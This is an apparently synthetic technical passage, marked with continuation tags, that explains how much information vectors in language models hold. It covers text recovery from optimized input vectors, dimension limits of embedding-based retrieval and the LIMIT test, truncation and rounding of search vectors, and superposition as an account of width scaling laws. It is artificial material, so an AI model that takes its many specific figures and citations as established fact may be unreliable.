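| Llama-3.2-3B | 3,072 | 1,024 | 460 | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 1,568 | 792 | 28% |

The last column is for books and leaves out tokens the model would have predicted without the vector. The random words are a control, since a model can't guess them from its knowledge of language. Llama-3.1-8B still recovered 792 tokens of random words. It did equally well on books and on fan fiction published after its release, so it wasn't simply recalling books from its training data.

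How much text a vector can store depends more on how unpredictable the text is than on its length. For Llama-3.1-8B, the vector removed about 4,900 bits of uncertainty from passages of books and 4,500 bits from random words. The model fully reconstructed texts with less uncertainty than this. For texts with more, the vector still removed about the same number of bits. By this measure, the vector used only 7% of its 65,536 bits.

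How much text a model can recover from a vector depends on more than the vector's width. Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3.2-1B have the same width, but the Llama model recovered texts three times as long. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) kept only the first layers of Qwen3-8B, retrained them briefly, and repeated the search. The model could recover 119 tokens from a vector with one layer, 625 with eight, and 774 with all 36. The vector had the same width each time, so the extra capacity came from the layers that decode it.

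### Vectors that a model doesn't produce

Kuratov and colleagues note that trained encoders, which have to compute a vector from a text in one pass, rarely compress text more than tenfold without loss. Optimizing a vector directly is much easier, because the search can test many vectors against the frozen model and move anywhere in the space, including far from any token's embedding row or internal state. Its success shows that a suitable vector exists, but the model may not have weights that would produce it.

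The recovered texts were also less reliable than 99% accuracy suggests. When Llama-3.1-8B had to generate 1,568 tokens without being given the correct earlier ones, accuracy fell from 99.96% to 40% on average. Tarasov and colleagues found that the errors were mostly in the first two tokens, after which the model continued from a wrong beginning. They then lengthened the text one token at a time and required perfect recall at every step. This still gave 1,438 tokens on average, so a single vector can store that many tokens.

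However, the vectors interfere with other tasks. Tarasov and colleagues placed a vector before the text it encoded and tested the model on choosing a plausible continuation. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 62% to 41%, even though the model could still read the original text. On exam questions that required a written answer, accuracy fell almost to zero, while a random vector did little harm. Blocking attention to the vector in the first several layers restored accuracy on continuations but prevented the model from recovering the text. The vector therefore seems to work by steering the early layers in a way that disrupts their normal computation.

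A text can have several equally good vectors. Searches with different learning rates found vectors that were nearly perpendicular to each other. Tarasov and colleagues trained a shared 256-dimensional subspace for 50 texts with SmolLM2-1.7B, and the model recovered 742 tokens per text. This is expected, because any 50 vectors fit into 50 dimensions. When the researchers kept the subspace fixed and searched it for vectors encoding 50 new texts, the model recovered only about nine tokens. These vectors therefore share no small subspace that could replace the full width.

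### Which search results a vector can return

In a search system, the width of the vectors limits which sets of documents can rank first. *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that give each query and each document one vector and rank documents by dot product. The 2025 preprint explains the limit through matrix rank. A table of the scores, with one row per query and one column per document, has rank at most d, the width of the vectors.

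Suppose there are three documents, A, B and C, and three queries that should each return a different pair. In one dimension, each document is a number, and a query multiplies all three numbers by the same factor. This either keeps their order or reverses it, so the middle document is always among the top two, and no query can return only the other two.

Two dimensions are enough. Place the documents at 120 degrees to one another and point each query directly away from the document it should exclude:

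| Query | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should return A and B | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1 |
| Should return A and C | 1/2 | −1 | 1/2 |
| Should return B and C | −1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Every row adds up to zero, so the third column follows from the other two and the table has rank 2.

In a large enough collection, embeddings need at least 2k dimensions for queries to be able to return every possible set of k documents, and 2k + 1 dimensions are always enough. At any fixed width, some sets therefore can't be returned by any query, but at a width of 4,096 this is guaranteed only for sets of more than 2,048 documents. The size of the collection hardly matters, provided that the computer can distinguish arbitrarily small differences in score.

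Real systems need larger differences. The published theorem requires every relevant document to score at least g higher than every irrelevant one, with all vectors of length 1. Queries for different sets must then be at least g apart, so balls of radius g/2 around them don't overlap. Comparing volumes, as for covering numbers, gives

number of possible sets ≤ (1 + 2/g)^d

For a million documents and a gap of 0.2, vectors need at least 12 dimensions to return every possible pair and at least 52 to return every possible set of ten. For sets of 100, the formula gives 425 dimensions, but no width is enough. If the 100 relevant documents have perpendicular vectors, the best query scores only 1/√100 = 0.1 with each of them and 0 with the rest, which is less than the required gap of 0.2.

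Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026), in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, proved that a gap of about 1/√k is the best possible and that a width of order k log(n/k), where n is the number of documents, is enough to come close to it. This is the same formula as for recovering k active features by sparse optimization, and it explains how vectors with about 1,000 coordinates can be used to search billions of documents. The construction with 2k + 1 dimensions is impractical by comparison, because its proof guarantees a gap of only about 10^−25 for pairs among a million documents.

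### A search test with simple questions

Weller and colleagues also built a test called LIMIT, which has 50,000 short descriptions of people, such as "Jon Durben likes Quokkas and Apples", and 1,000 questions like "Who likes Quokkas?" Each question has two correct answers, and together the questions cover nearly all pairs of 46 people. The best single-vector model, Promptriever, found 18.9% of the correct descriptions in its top 100 results, and Gemini Embed found 10.0%. BM25, an older method based on matching words, found 93.6%.

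The difficulty in this test seems to be learning to place new queries correctly, and the test doesn't show that the vectors are too narrow. In a smaller version with only the 46 people, Promptriever still found just 54% of the answers in its top two results, using 4,096 dimensions. But when Weller and colleagues optimized the query and document vectors directly, 12 dimensions were enough to answer every question about 46 people. A model they fine-tuned on the test questions themselves found 85.5% of the answers with only 32 dimensions. Fine-tuning on similar questions about other things hardly helped on the full test.

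*Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard Even When Vector Retrieval Is Geometrically Easy* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for more realistic tests, where search models often perform far worse than the arrangement of their document vectors would allow.

The stricter limit found in the experiment with directly optimized vectors came from the training method, not the vector space. In that experiment, the number of documents at which Weller and colleagues could no longer return every pair of documents rose from 10 at a width of 4 to 626 at a width of 45. Extending this curve gave 250 million documents at a width of 4,096. Bangachev and colleagues repeated the experiment with a loss that scores each document against a query separately instead of comparing documents with one another. They needed close to five dimensions, the theoretical minimum for pairs, almost regardless of the number of documents.

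### Shortening search vectors

Many search systems save storage by keeping only the first coordinates of each vector. Matryoshka training prepares a model for this by also training shortened versions of its vectors. Gemini Embed and Qwen3 Embed were trained this way, but Promptriever was not. The preprint by Weller and colleagues reports how often the correct people were in the top ten of the 46. Random guessing would put them there 22% of the time.

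| Coordinates kept | Gemini Embed | Qwen3 Embed | Promptriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 46.9% | 41.6% | 52.1% |
| 1,024 | 69.9% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| 2,048 | 70.3% | 51.5% | 83.6% |
| All | 72.4% (3,072) | 52.3% (4,096) | 90.0% (4,096) |

Qwen3 Embed lost less than one point when its vectors were halved, while Promptriever lost more than six. The second half of Qwen3 Embed's coordinates therefore adds little on this test. Those coordinates could be empty, repeat information from the first half, or hold details that matter only for other searches. Testing the second half alone would distinguish empty coordinates from redundant ones.

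Shortening vectors can also appear to do little damage until accuracy suddenly drops. *Provable Accuracy Collapse in Embedding-Based Representations under Dimensionality Mismatch* (2026) studies comparisons of the form "A is closer to B than to C". Some sets of comparisons fit perfectly in D dimensions, but below a constant fraction of D, no arrangement is guaranteed to satisfy more than about half of them, which a single dimension can always achieve. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't predict where a particular model will fail.

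Shortening a finished vector is also different from training a narrower one. *Scaling Laws for Embedding Dimension in Information Retrieval* (2026) made the search vectors narrower and wider independently of the width of the model's internal states, and found that search performance followed a predictable curve.

Sparse vectors save storage in another way. BM25 in effect gives each document a vector with one coordinate for every word in the vocabulary, nearly all of them zero. A description in LIMIT has about 100 tokens, so a list of its nonzero coordinates takes around 3,300 bits, a twentieth of what a dense vector with 4,096 coordinates needs. The sparse vector also gives better results on LIMIT, despite being much wider. But each coordinate stands for one exact word, so when Weller and colleagues replaced the words in the descriptions with synonyms, BM25's score fell by 89%, to below that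 of most dense models.

### Rounding each coordinate

Storing coordinates with fewer bits tests how much precision a model needs, not how many dimensions it uses. A model can use every direction in the space and still tolerate rounding, because the errors in different coordinates largely cancel out in a dot product.

Suppose a vector of width 4,096 is the sum of 20 random feature directions. Its coordinates roughly follow a normal distribution. If we round them to the best available levels, the noise in reading a feature, relative to its signal, increases by about

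- 0.5% with four bits per coordinate,
- 6% with two bits, and
- 25% with one bit, which records only the sign.

Keeping only the sign of each coordinate shrinks the vector from 65,536 bits to 4,096 and raises the noise from 0.07 to 0.09. A threshold halfway between the expected values for absent and present features can still pick out 20 active features from a million almost without error. Cutting the vector to 256 full-precision coordinates instead would save as much storage, but it would raise the noise to 0.28 and produce tens of thousands of false positives.

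Search vectors can tolerate rounding for a similar reason. Rounding a vector of length 1 to four bits per coordinate moves it by about 0.1, so its dot product with a query changes by at most that much. If relevant documents score more than 0.2 higher than irrelevant ones, they will still rank above them after rounding. Bangachev and colleagues show that a larger gap permits coarser rounding.

Real models tolerate low precision less well, partly because a few coordinates of an internal state are often much larger than the rest. When He and colleagues coded matrix inputs at three bits per number, they lost little accuracy, but the 1.25-bit keys and values of Cheong and colleagues caused large losses on some tests. These results show that models don't need 16 bits per coordinate, but they don't show that any coordinates are unnecessary.

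### Why wider models have lower loss

Making models wider improves them, which suggests that they use the added width. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) proposes that width helps by reducing interference between features. When many features share d dimensions, the average squared overlap between two feature directions is about 1/d. If one feature is active, the squared errors in reading the others are proportional to their squared overlaps with it. Doubling the width should therefore halve the loss from interference.

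They tested the idea on small ReLU autoencoders with 10,240 features and widths d from 8 to 1,024. They controlled how many features each network stored by changing a training term that shrinks or lengthens feature directions. When a network stored only about as many features as it had dimensions, its loss depended on how common the omitted features were. When networks stored all the features, the loss fell roughly as 1/d, with exponents of 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89 for three very different patterns of feature frequency.

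Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated tokens as features and found that the average squared overlap between rows of the output head fell roughly as 1/d, though the data were noisy. To the models' losses they fitted

loss = C/d^α + a constant for each model family and set of texts

The best exponent α was 0.91 ± 0.04. At that exponent, doubling the width removes about 47% of the part of the loss that depends on width.

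This agrees with the theory but doesn't establish that interference causes the loss. Wider models in these families also have more layers, and *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) finds that loss is also inversely proportional to depth. In the models Liu and colleagues studied, the number of parameters grows roughly as d^2.5. The number of parameters is also roughly proportional to depth times d², so depth grows about as √d. A mixture of losses from width and depth could therefore give an exponent between 0.5 and 1, even if neither followed the fitted curve exactly.

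Other mechanisms can produce 1/d scaling without superposition. For example, if d parts of a network make independent errors on the same task, averaging their outputs makes the squared error fall as 1/d. Superposition also doesn't always give an exponent of 1. *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) reports an exponent of 1.30 in a related small network. Guo and colleagues found that the loss falls as 1/d only above the critical width at which every feature gets a direction, and depends only weakly on width below it.

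A stronger test would change the width or the amount of superposition in a language model while keeping everything else the same. This is difficult because doubling the width quadruples the number of weights in each layer. *The Model Shape Behind Scaling Laws* (2026) compared 152 combinations of width and depth at twelve fixed parameter counts, so its wider models had to have fewer layers. Lower loss in wider models is good evidence that width helps, but the benefit may come from the larger matrices as well as from the extra room in the vectors.
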